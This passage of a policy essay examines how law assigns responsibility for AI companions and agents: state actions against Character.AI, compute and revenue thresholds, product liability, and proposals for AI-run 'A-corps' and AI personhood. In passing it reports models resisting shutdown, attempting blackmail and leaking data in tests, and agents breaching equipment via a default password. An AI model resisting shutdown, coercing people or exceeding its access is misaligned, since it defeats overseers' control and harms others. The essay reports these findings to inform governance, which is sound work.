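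The order allowed claims about how a company had designed and presented its characters to survive a first challenge. It did not hold that a persona is a product or give a character any legal status, and every defendant was a human or a company. The order binds no other court. No jury decided whether the Daenerys character contributed to the death, and no appeal court reviewed the ruling on speech.

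### Enforcement and bankruptcy in 2026

State attorneys general have pursued the same company through other laws. Kentucky sued it and its founders in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that some chatbots were modelled on children's characters from *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, and that others called themselves doctors and gave minors mental health advice. The state is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation.

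Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes to sell or license all or substantially all of its assets, and KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026) names Walt Disney as the buyer of some of them. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect users in any sale. One of their concerns, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), was that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors' access. In November, 42 state attorneys general tried to stop the company from selling users' conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Bell's *State AGs are trying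 to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* (2026) reports that, according to officials, these include explicit conversations with children.

A sale like this can split a persona among several buyers. One might acquire the right to use the character, another the chats in which users confided in it, and a third the model. The old company's voluntary promises may not bind any of them, but SB 243 would apply to whichever buyer next offered the companions to Californians.

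### New names, new models and millions of characters

If a regulator ordered Company B to withdraw Mira, Company B could launch Mila the next day with the same traits and memories. A rule about a named character therefore needs a test of sameness, as rules about fine-tuned models do, but nobody has proposed a threshold for personality as simple as a third of the training compute. The four laws mostly avoid this problem. Mila would still sustain relationships, and AB 489 covers words that only imply a licence, so swapping "nurse" for "clinician on duty" might not help. Company B would have a better chance of avoiding New York's law by removing features than by changing the name. That may do little harm, because a Mira that no longer remembers users or asks about their feelings is also less likely to make them dependent on it.

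There are too many characters for a regulator to approve one by one. Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users, according to Kentucky's complaint, which cites a statistics site. If one in ten made a single character, a regulator would have two million to review. The companion laws put the duty on the platform instead. This is fair to the extent that custom characters depend mainly on the company's own programming and training data, as Garcia alleged. The platform can also search two million descriptions for the word "therapist" much more easily than a government could.

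A persona that runs on several models is harder to deal with. Suppose Mira uses Company A's variant for paying customers and a cheaper model for everyone else, and only the cheaper one gives dangerous medical advice. Suspending Mira would also shut down the version that works, while the cheaper model could still give the same advice under other names. Experiments can test whether a persona behaves consistently from one model to another, but a regulator can't assume that it does.

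Rules on personas also do nothing about stolen weights, because a thief can use the weights without the Mira persona. An agent that probes a router may have no persona for the rules to cover. When someone runs a companion at home on published weights, there is no separate operator for the rules to bind.

Defenders can reply that these laws regulate presentation and reliance, and that a ban on false medical titles isn't meant to prevent the theft of model weights. If Nurse Mira runs on five models, users get the same false impression from all five. Company B can correct it by removing the title, and a regulator can order that without finding out which model answered whom. This reply is convincing for deception and emotional dependence, where the harm comes through the character, but much weaker for bad advice. Mira's user may have known that Mira was an AI, seen a reminder every three hours,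 and stopped taking the tablets anyway.

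## The case for rules on the companies and people behind the system

If Mira's advice puts a user in hospital, somebody has to pay for the harm and somebody has to change the product. Only people and companies can do either, so some people see the choice between weights, instances and personas as a distraction. Company B can lose money in a lawsuit, and it can dismiss a manager or rewrite a prompt to avoid a second one.

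Humans and companies already bear the duties in every law described so far. The stronger claim is that a company should also be the target, so that facts about the company determine whether a rule applies. Safety regulation can do this before harm occurs, by singling out large developers. Liability law applies afterwards, depending on who made, changed or used the thing that caused the harm.

### Regulating large developers

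*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues for the first approach in detail. It begins by arguing that thresholds for models quickly go out of date. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

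A legislature that keeps a compute threshold also has to decide what to count. If a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all of that use count as training? If a regulated model produces a more efficient design, does the law cover a small model built to that design? Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions have too many reasonable answers, and that states would choose different ones. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would have another problem, because a developer could avoid regulation by not testing for them.

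Some risks don't come from any one model. A rival might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for danger. A developer might also own two models that are dangerous only together, such as a very capable agent that knows nothing about making pathogens and a weaker model that knows how to make them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where an internal failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Drugs, by contrast, rarely become riskier after leaving the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

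Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. In 2025 they counted five to ten firms at the American frontier. A covered developer might have to file regular reports on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in the models it was training, storing or using, and report big decisions in between. The law would not need to define when a fine-tuned model becomes a new one, because the developer would have to file the same report either way.

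Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a developer could try to evade the rules by dividing its spending among several companies. They reply that banking law already has tests for companies under common control, and that so few firms are involved that such an attempt would be obvious. They also concede, more significantly, that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. For those models, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". They think rules on the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be adequate.

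A very small developer could train a dangerous model. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required reports on general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Bullock and colleagues, 2024, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*). At the rental price assumed earlier for Mira's training, 10^23 operations cost about $110,000. The $1 billion test is roughly 9,000 times that amount, so a university laboratory could train such a model and stay far below it.

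The number of capable developers may also grow. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects many more companies to produce frontier models if progress stops depending on enormous training runs. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, would target models again, using a definition based on dangerous capabilities that a federal agency keeps updating. That would treat equally capable models alike, whoever made them, but it would also bring back the incentive not to test.

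Rules on large developers seem well suited to finding out what happens inside the companies with the most advanced systems. The biology laboratory needs a different rule, and the executive order's threshold for biological models is a better pattern for it than a spending test.

### Two thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act base a developer's duties on both the model it trains and its revenue. A developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". If its revenue also exceeds $500 million a year, it is a "large frontier developer" with further duties. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the same two figures for New York, where the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

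In California, a developer that meets only the first test still has some duties. ZwillGen, a law firm, says every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the law's civil penalties apply to large developers and reach $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to them, which is not much of a deterrent unless violations multiply or customers notice.

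New York first defined a "large developer" as a company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster.

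Revenue and spending can point in different directions, as four invented companies show.

| Company | Largest training run | Annual revenue | Annual AI development budget | Under SB 53 and RAISE | Under the $1 billion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | 5 × 10^26 | $10 billion | $8 billion | Large frontier developer | Covered |
| Start-up that has sold nothing yet | 2 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | Frontier developer, but not a large one | Covered |
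| Small company with a distilled model | 10^25 | $20 million | $30 million | Outside both categories | Not covered |
| Retailer that fine-tunes a published model | 10^24 | $50 billion | $40 million | Outside both categories | Not covered |

Under a revenue test, a start-up with no customers could have the most powerful model in the country and still escape the heavier duties until the year after its sales passed $500 million. One advantage of the test is that accountants already calculate revenue, whereas a company can argue about which of its engineers' salaries count as AI development.

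Neither approach covers the small company with the distilled model. New York's original law had a clause on distillation, but Maldonado reports that the amendment removed it. Even that clause would not have covered this company, because the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models.

### Computing that training thresholds miss

Both states still use training compute as their first test, but it is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. When governments first proposed compute thresholds, the initial training on a large body of text took about 99% of the total compute. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put later training at 10 to 20% of the total and expected that share to rise. A law can account for this by counting later training, as SB 53 does.

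Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that computing during use can replace much of a model's training, but it is harder to count. By the formula used for the export control, a model with 500 billion weights performs about 10^12 operations for each token it reads or writes. If it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning to answer a hard question, the answer takes about 10^17 operations. A billion such answers take 10^26 operations, as many as the training threshold, but none of them count towards it.

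Caputo explains that regulators get less warning when models improve through reasoning during use. Large training runs need scarce chips and a great deal of energy, so governments could see who was preparing one. Regulators could also roughly predict a model's performance from the size of its training run, because researchers had found regular relationships between the two. The EU's threshold counts the "cumulative compute" used for training, and Caputo thinks courts would have to stretch the phrase quite far to include reasoning.

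The fixed compute threshold covers more and more models. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test keeps the heavier duties from spreading to all the developers of these models. California's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, though only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself.

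### The airline that blamed its chatbot

Liability law doesn't depend on any of these thresholds. In one small claim, a tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot without deciding what a chatbot is.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that its answer linked to the correct policy.

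In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The often-repeated claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" is the tribunal's summary of what this argument implied. The tribunal called it "a remarkable submission" and replied that a chatbot is just part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had breached its duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer.

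The result is sensible, but it is a weak precedent. An employee represented the airline, which did not explain its main argument. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, notes that apparently nobody presented evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had designed it. The tribunal therefore did not have to divide the blame between the airline and a supplier, which is the hard part of the Mira case.

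### California bars the excuse

In 2025 California's legislature ruled out this sort of defence before a better-prepared defendant tried it. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of the defence succeeding and cited Moffatt as a failed attempt.

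Those three verbs cover everyone in the Mira case. Company A developed the model, and Company B modified it and used it in an app. Neither can defend itself by arguing that Mira acted on her own, but each can still argue that the other was at fault, that its own conduct didn't cause the injury, or that nobody could have foreseen it. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared the bill would exclude evidence on these points, but the final text expressly allows it.

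AB 316 is therefore narrower than it first appears. As one of its supporters told the committee, it doesn't make anyone liable or make a claim easier to prove. The user in hospital would still have to show, for example, that Company B had been careless. And a company that can't argue that the AI acted on its own can still argue that the AI's behaviour was unforeseeable, which may be nearly the same defence when a system does something none of its makers expected.

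### The EU's liability without fault

The EU's new product liability law removes the need to prove carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires an injured person to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and a court must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it.

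The directive treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or reaches it over the internet, which settles a question that divided the claims in Garcia. Company B could not escape liability by printing "Mira is not a doctor" on every screen, because the recitals (the explanatory text before the rules) state that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. They add that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm.

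Company B could still argue that a sentence about heart medicine is information. The directive's recitals exclude information from the meaning of "product", giving the contents of e-books and media files as examples. The user would answer that the sentence came from running the software, and that the defect lay in how the software behaved. The user's reading fits the directive's purpose better, but no court has yet had to choose between the two.

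The user would also have difficulty proving the claim, since Company B has the logs and Company A has the weights. If the user presents a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the user needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can then try to disprove the defect or the link.

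The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Moffatt. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell agents under their own brand, and notes that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

### Developer, modifier and operator

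Company B both trained Mira and runs the app. To separate the roles, suppose instead that Company B only did the extra training and sold its variant to Company D, which wrote the system prompt and offers the app under its own name.

Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety law sets no test of its own, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. The amount of compute does not matter. Company B's training could therefore easily qualify if Company A had never considered companions, even though the training was far too small to pass the European Commission's one-third test.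 If it does qualify, liability depends on where the fault arose.

| Source of the bad advice | Company A, developer | Company B, modifier | Company D, operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's original training | Liable for a defective component | Liable, unless it proves the fault lay in a part its training did not affect | Liable for the app |
| Company B's friendly training | Not liable if it proves the fault probably arose after the model left its control | Liable | Liable for the app |
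| Company D's system prompt | Not liable if it proves Company D's design was to blame | Not liable if it proves the same | Liable for the app |

Company D is liable in every row because it sells the finished product. The user can claim the full amount from any liable company, which can then try to recover some of it from the others. The user therefore doesn't have to work out which file or instruction produced the sentence before suing. A court may reduce the payment if the user was also at fault, perhaps for stopping the tablets without calling a doctor, but no contract between the companies can reduce it.

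The modifier's defence in the first row suits machines better than models. Someone who replaces a van's engine can show that the original brakes failed. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, and even a separate adapter affects the model's answers as a whole. Company B may therefore struggle to identify a "part" that its training did not affect. It could instead run the same conversation many times through Company A's original model and its own variant, and compare how often each gave the bad advice.

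Company A's liability depends partly on how it released the model. If Company B did its training through Company A's API, Company A arguably consented to the change and kept control of the product, in which case it could not use the defence in the second row. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If Company A's published model qualified for that exemption, Company A would not be liable under the directive, and Company D would be liable for any fault in the model. It is uncertain whether published weights qualify, because the recital describes openly shared source code and a developer may publish weights to win customers.

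In California the same user would have to prove what each company did wrong, unless a court accepted a product defect claim. Judging by Moffatt, Company D would be the easiest to sue, because it presented Mira to the public. Company D could then offer evidence that Company B's training had caused the problem.

### When nobody suitable can pay

Liability does little when the responsible person is unknown, bankrupt or abroad, or could not have prevented the harm. The EU directive partly addresses this by letting the user claim against the importer or authorised representative of a manufacturer outside the EU. If no responsible company in the EU can be identified, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. These rules may help when an app comes through a shop or a reseller, but they do nothing for someone hurt by an anonymous agent running on downloaded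 weights.

Bankruptcy is a practical concern, as Character.AI's filing in October showed. The directive allows but does not require EU countries to set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate victims who can't recover damages from an insolvent company.

Another objection is that if humans lose control of their agents, as Arbel and colleagues expect, the threat of punishment can't make them prevent the harm. Defenders reply with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Suppose that Company D takes every reasonable precaution and Mira still injures one user in a million each year, at a cost of €500,000 per injury. Company D would pay nothing under a rule based on carelessness, but under strict liability it would pay an average of 50 cents per user per year. It would then have a reason to invent new precautions, raise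 its price, or stop Mira discussing medicines.

The EU directive does not go this far. A company escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. Developers whose models do unexpected things will probably rely on this defence often. Governments may remove it only for specific types of product, and only if doing so is proportionate and in the public interest. The directive also covers only products that have reached the market or gone into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, and in October members of the European Parliament were divided over reviving such rules, according to *Von der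 Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Strict liability also works only if the defendant can pay. With ten million users, Company D would owe about €5 million a year for injuries, and if it had only €2 million, it could ignore the other €3 million. The usual answer is mandatory insurance. An insurer would pay the victims, charge Company D according to the risk, and perhaps refuse cover until the company added a filter for medical questions. The EU directive doesn't require insurance, though the Commission must report on whether companies can get it.

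Insurers would find the first policies hard to price because they have few past claims to learn from, and no ordinary policy could cover a catastrophe that injured millions of people. Anonymous users are another problem. When a driver flees or has no insurance, a common fund pays the victims, and insured drivers support that fund through their premiums. A fund for AI could work the same way, but it would make careful companies pay for harm caused by people who run agents in secret, and it would give those people no added reason to be careful.

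## Proposals to make AI systems, or entities run by them, legal persons

Some scholars would fill the gaps in liability law by allowing lawsuits against an AI system itself or an organisation that AI systems run. The defendant would have to be a *legal person*, meaning an entity that can hold legal rights and duties. Humans are legal persons, and so are companies, which can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in their own names.

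A court has to be able to tell one legal person from another so that it knows whom to notify of a lawsuit, whose money to take, and who still owes a debt from five years ago. Alexander, Simon and Pinard point out in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) that this is hard with AI systems because people copy, update, merge and delete them. If Company A's model became a legal person and Company B copied it, which copy would owe the original's debts? If Company B merged it with another model, would the merged model owe the debts of both? If Company B deleted it the day before a judgment, the winner would have nobody to collect from.

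The policy debate began with robots, which are easier to identify and count than software because they have bodies. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Alexander and colleagues say the aim was to give victims someone to claim from when no particular human was at fault. In 2018, 285 politicians, researchers and other experts objected in an open letter that machines lack free will, self-awareness and moral agency. The Parliament's later resolutions have not revived the idea, according to Ehrett's *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), a critique published by the Institute for Family Studies.

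### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues compare thin identity, which links an AI's acts to a responsible human, to the banking rules that tie each account to a known customer. They consider thick identity, which separates agents by their goals, a newer and harder problem. In their usage, even a system that isn't conscious has a goal if it acts in ways that tend to bring about some result and tries another way when the first one fails.

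They think thin identity can't be enough, and compare AI agents to employees. Suppose a Wal-Mart employee murdered several people and the law could punish only Wal-Mart. Punishing the company would help if a manager had ordered the killings or ignored warnings. Usually, though, the company could not have known, and it can't watch every employee all day. The employee knows the plan and can choose not to carry it out, so the law needs a way to deter the employee too.

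An AI agent is in a similar position, they argue, because nobody fully controls its goals. These come from its original training data, later training in values and problem-solving, the system prompt, the user's request and whatever it encounters while working. In simulations where a model's goals conflicted, some leading models attempted blackmail or leaked sensitive information without being asked. Having a human check every decision would remove most of the reason for using an agent.

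The comparison understates what companies can do with AI agents. Wal-Mart can't test an employee in 10,000 simulated shifts before the first real one, or retrain every employee overnight, but Company B can do both with Mira. But the argument gets stronger as agents work longer without supervision and testing predicts less of what they will do.

### Anna and Betty

Even if penalties can deter AI agents, the law has to penalize the agent that did wrong. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. The law has to treat the twins as two agents and punish Betty for what she does.

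In a second version, each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna now has a reason to confess to Betty's crimes, so that Betty can carry on. She might also give Betty all her money before a court can take it. Here the law has to treat the twins as one agent and punish both when either does wrong.

The same choice arises with Mira's 10,000 conversations. If each instance seeks only its own user's approval, penalizing one gives the others no reason to change. If they all pursue a common goal, such as keeping people subscribed, losing one instance does little to hinder that goal, and an effective penalty would have to reach them all. The weights file is identical in both cases, so a court couldn't tell the cases apart by counting files.

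Researchers have a little evidence about what models treat as themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. o3 resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. This evidence is weak, because rewording a prompt can change a model's behaviour for many reasons.

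The paper lists six difficulties in finding the boundaries of an AI agent. One is swarms, such as the 17 extra Claudes in the home internet story. Another is that models from different companies may cooperate toward a shared goal, while two copies of the same model may not share one. A third is gradual replacement, in which an agent may receive new weights, a new prompt and new memories until nothing of the original remains. Courts have no theory for deciding when the old agent ended.

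Some agents also begin and end within seconds and others over years, so one rule is unlikely to suit them all. Copying makes it hard to identify an agent, because someone can copy the weights alone, the weights with the prompt, or the whole conversation so far, and two full copies have equal claims to be the original. The last difficulty is that nobody can read an agent's goals from billions of weights, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

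### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues set aside these six problems. They propose that the law create an entity with clear boundaries, called an algorithmic corporation or A-corp, and let AI systems organize themselves inside it. Humans would own the A-corp and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

Suppose an entrepreneur, Omar, wants an AI agent to run a companion business with little supervision. He registers an A-corp, discloses that he owns it and puts in $50,000. The registry gives the A-corp a number and records its public key. Omar gives the matching private key to an AI manager. Whoever holds the private key can spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager can give other AI systems tokens that grant narrower powers, like the one that limited Ana's booking agent to one clinic. When one of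 these systems places an order, the seller checks the signature against the registry, which should take a fraction of a second.

The law would treat everything done with a valid credential as the A-corp's own act. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the scope of their job, but an A-corp could not. If Omar's AI manager gave broad powers to another agent and that agent emptied the account, the manager would have no legal claim, because the law would recognise only the A-corp, not the systems inside it.

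Omar could lose his $50,000 but would normally keep his house. Arbel and colleagues favour this limited liability partly because it would encourage people to register. A court could still make Omar pay from his own money if he had given the A-corp too little capital, mixed its funds with his or used it to hide a fraud. He would also be liable for any harm he ordered. If limited liability proved too lenient, Arbel and colleagues would accept a stricter rule, up to unlimited liability.

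This scheme handles copying and merging well because the legal person is the registered entity, not the weights, the manager or any instance. Copying the model's weights does not create another A-corp. The A-corp still owes its debts if the model is replaced or deleted, just as an ordinary company still owes its debts when its staff leave.

The US states of Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which are governed by software rules, although Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human. Arbel and colleagues see these organisations as a precedent but reject the anonymity that usually comes with their blockchain technology.

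The registry could also publish what each agent is permitted to do, such as trade in one market up to $10,000 until a certain date, so that sellers would not have to guess whether an agent had authority. Changes of ownership would take effect only once the registry had publicly recorded them. Arbel and colleagues add that a credential need not reveal the owner to the other party in an ordinary transaction, just as a shop can take a card without learning much about the cardholder. This seems hard to reconcile with public ownership records, since a shop could look up the A-corp's number. Unless the law restricts such searches, a person who uses an A-corp for private errands would have less privacy than Ana, whose name Company B could keep in a separate table.

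They doubt that enough people would register voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it. Some agents will lie about who they are, some buyers prefer anonymous sellers, and some businesses would rather not ask who they are dealing with. They therefore propose eventually requiring AI agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and requiring businesses to check the agents' credentials. A lighter version would begin with high-risk fields such as finance and health care.

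### Would A-corps behave like single agents?

Registration gives A-corps thin identity fairly directly, because each one has a named owner. Thick identity depends on an economic prediction, which Arbel and colleagues base on their "resource constraint thesis". An agent with any goal needs money, permissions and above all computing power, and the A-corp holds these. They therefore expect its AI manager to give wide powers only to systems that share its goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly will waste their resources and fail. The survivors will act like single agents with consistent goals, so a fine that takes their property will change what they do.

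For the prediction to hold, agents must, among other things, have goals that last long enough for a future penalty to matter. An agent that exists for ten minutes to book an appointment may have no such goals. The manager of an A-corp is more likely to have them, especially if it keeps a record of its plans, because a new instance that reads the record each morning may continue the same project.

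Agents must also respond to legal penalties. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the expected penalties change. This is some evidence that models can reason about a penalty when someone describes it. It is less clear that an agent three days into a difficult task would think about a lawsuit that nobody had mentioned. Alexander and colleagues describe a pilot that tested rewards, in which researchers tried to encourage good behaviour by donating to a charity of Claude's choice. They suggest that a model able to hold assets could receive more dependable rewards.

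The need for resources looks like the safest premise, since no model can run without computing power. Arbel and colleagues compare stolen weights in a folder to DNA in a test tube, harmless until someone supplies what they need to run. But the premise must be that the agent needs *the A-corp's* resources, and it might find others. It could run on a supporter's home computer or on hacked machines, or pay a seller who doesn't check credentials. How much the need for resources constrains an agent therefore depends on how many sellers of computing do check, which is more a matter of law enforcement than of economics.

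Because Omar owns the A-corp, he can take the profits as dividends and close it if the business does well, so its AI manager may gain little from protecting its assets. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that an owner might let the AI spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. The owner would then be paying for projects that no human chose, to give the AI something to lose.

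The AI manager also has to judge which other systems share its goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine one Claude instance told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen. The first holds the key and can't tell whether the second will help or divert the money. It might start by letting the second compare taxi fares to the airport, then widen its permissions as trust grows. A cautious employer does the same, and nothing prevents an AI from doing so. But an instance may know its own goals poorly, and it has no special insight into a model from another company.

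Competition is supposed to correct the errors. If a manager shares its key with a rival, both will rush to spend the money on their own projects, and the A-corp will soon go bankrupt. This may weed out the worst cases, but an A-corp with confused goals could survive for years if it earned well or if Omar kept adding money. Markets also reward firms that hide the harm they do, and an A-corp could become perfectly consistent in its goals and use that consistency to avoid getting caught.

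The final premise is that an A-corp has enough to lose. Suppose that Omar's A-corp can earn an extra $10,000 by skipping a safety check, with a one in ten chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, so it should not skip the check. But the A-corp can't lose more than it has. If it does the check, it keeps its $50,000. If it skips the check, it has a nine in ten chance of ending up with $60,000 and a one in ten chance of ending up with nothing. That averages $54,000, so the A-corp gains $4,000 on average by skipping the check.

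An A-corp with starting capital of *K* dollars ends up with *K* if it behaves and an average of 0.9 × (*K* + 10,000) if it doesn't, so it does better by behaving only if *K* is more than $90,000. An AI manager that valued the A-corp's future earnings would be more careful, and a court might make Omar pay because he had put in too little capital. Still, the scheme seems to need minimum capital or compulsory insurance, as liability for ordinary companies does. Arbel and colleagues expect customers to demand well-funded A-corps for important deals, but accident victims who aren't customers can't make that demand.

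Another gap is that some harmful acts need no credential. An act done without a valid credential would not legally count as the A-corp's. That works for payments and contracts, because the other party can refuse to proceed without one. But in the story about the home network, the agents used a default password on a defence contractor's equipment, and nobody there would have asked for an A-corp number. An AI manager could use its A-corp only for lawful business and commit crimes without the credential. Investigators might still trace the computing power to the A-corp that had paid for it, if the seller had kept records.

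### Objections that the proposal anticipates

Arbel and colleagues respond to the objection that this treats software as if it had feelings by saying that their argument does not depend on fear or desire. A penalty works if the system changes course when its path to a result becomes more expensive. This answers that objection, but the prediction that systems will behave this way still has to be tested.

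A more serious worry is that an A-corp would give an AI a legal way to build wealth, and that the AI might behave well for years and then turn on people once it had enough. Arbel and colleagues answer that agents with harmful goals would seek resources anyway, and that with A-corps, courts could at least see and confiscate those resources. They add that agents that profited from a lawful economy would have less reason to rebel and some reason to stop others from rebelling.

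This answer is persuasive for the gradual accumulation of ordinary wealth, which a regulator could monitor and limit. It is weaker for a single catastrophe, because confiscation comes after the harm and the threat of losing money would not deter an agent that expected to escape the courts altogether.

They also consider whether successful A-corps would leave humans with little economic power. They reply that someone will receive the gains from automation in any case, perhaps a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also exclude A-corps from critical sectors or limit the size of those without a good record. These measures would work only if legislatures could still act against the interests of very wealthy A-corps and their owners.

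### Personhood in separate pieces

An A-corp receives a fairly standard set of corporate powers. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) instead propose letting lawmakers choose each power and duty separately. They treat personhood as a bundle of obligations, owed by and to the entity, that a society assembles to solve practical problems. Lawmakers could let an AI sign contracts and lose its assets in court without giving it a vote, and they would not first have to decide whether it was conscious. The idea of a bundle comes from research on property, where someone can have the right to use a piece of land without the right to sell it.

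Their main argument for imposing duties concerns agents with no owner. Software could earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner had died. If it caused harm, no responsible human could be found. They compare it to a ship, which a court can arrest under maritime law and sell to pay a claim, because shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies.

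In discussing obligations owed to an AI, Leibo and colleagues compare it to the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which gained legal personhood in 2017 after more than a century of struggle. The local Māori regard the river as an ancestor. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that has talked for decades to an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages, and wonder whether her great-grandchildren might come to feel a duty to protect it.

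Under this proposal, the legal person would be a long-running agent that remembers past interactions, not the underlying model. The agent would also need to be addressable, meaning that others could reliably identify it, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations. A registry entry or a cryptographic key could make it addressable.

This proposal is less precise than the A-corp about what happens when someone copies the agent. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its core software. Seizing the money would work much as it does for a company. Arresting the software would be harder because, unlike a ship held in port, an agent could keep working through a second copy. The address would identify only the copy that held it, so the law would need another rule for the other copies.

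### Companies and human beings as models

Alexander and colleagues reject the comparisons with ships and rivers. They argue that arresting a ship doesn't make it a person, but lets a court bind everyone with an interest in the ship, including people it can't find. Legal personhood for a river is also less unusual than it sounds, because the person is an organisation of humans who act for the river. In New Zealand, Māori and government representatives fill that role, whereas nobody is appointed to act for an AI agent whose owner has died.

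They distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can change their rights or dissolve them. It recognises human beings as persons, and can't simply withdraw their basic rights. International lawyers call this recognition *legal identity*, and a birth certificate usually establishes it. A company run by an AI can't progress from the first kind to the second.

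For the systems of 2025, Alexander and colleagues recommend neither. They think the law should keep treating chatbots as objects, because making them persons would cause more confusion than it removed. AI companies are already legal persons and can set up subsidiaries. An AI person with no money could not pay a judgment, and a company could create hundreds of AI persons to collect copyrights very quickly.

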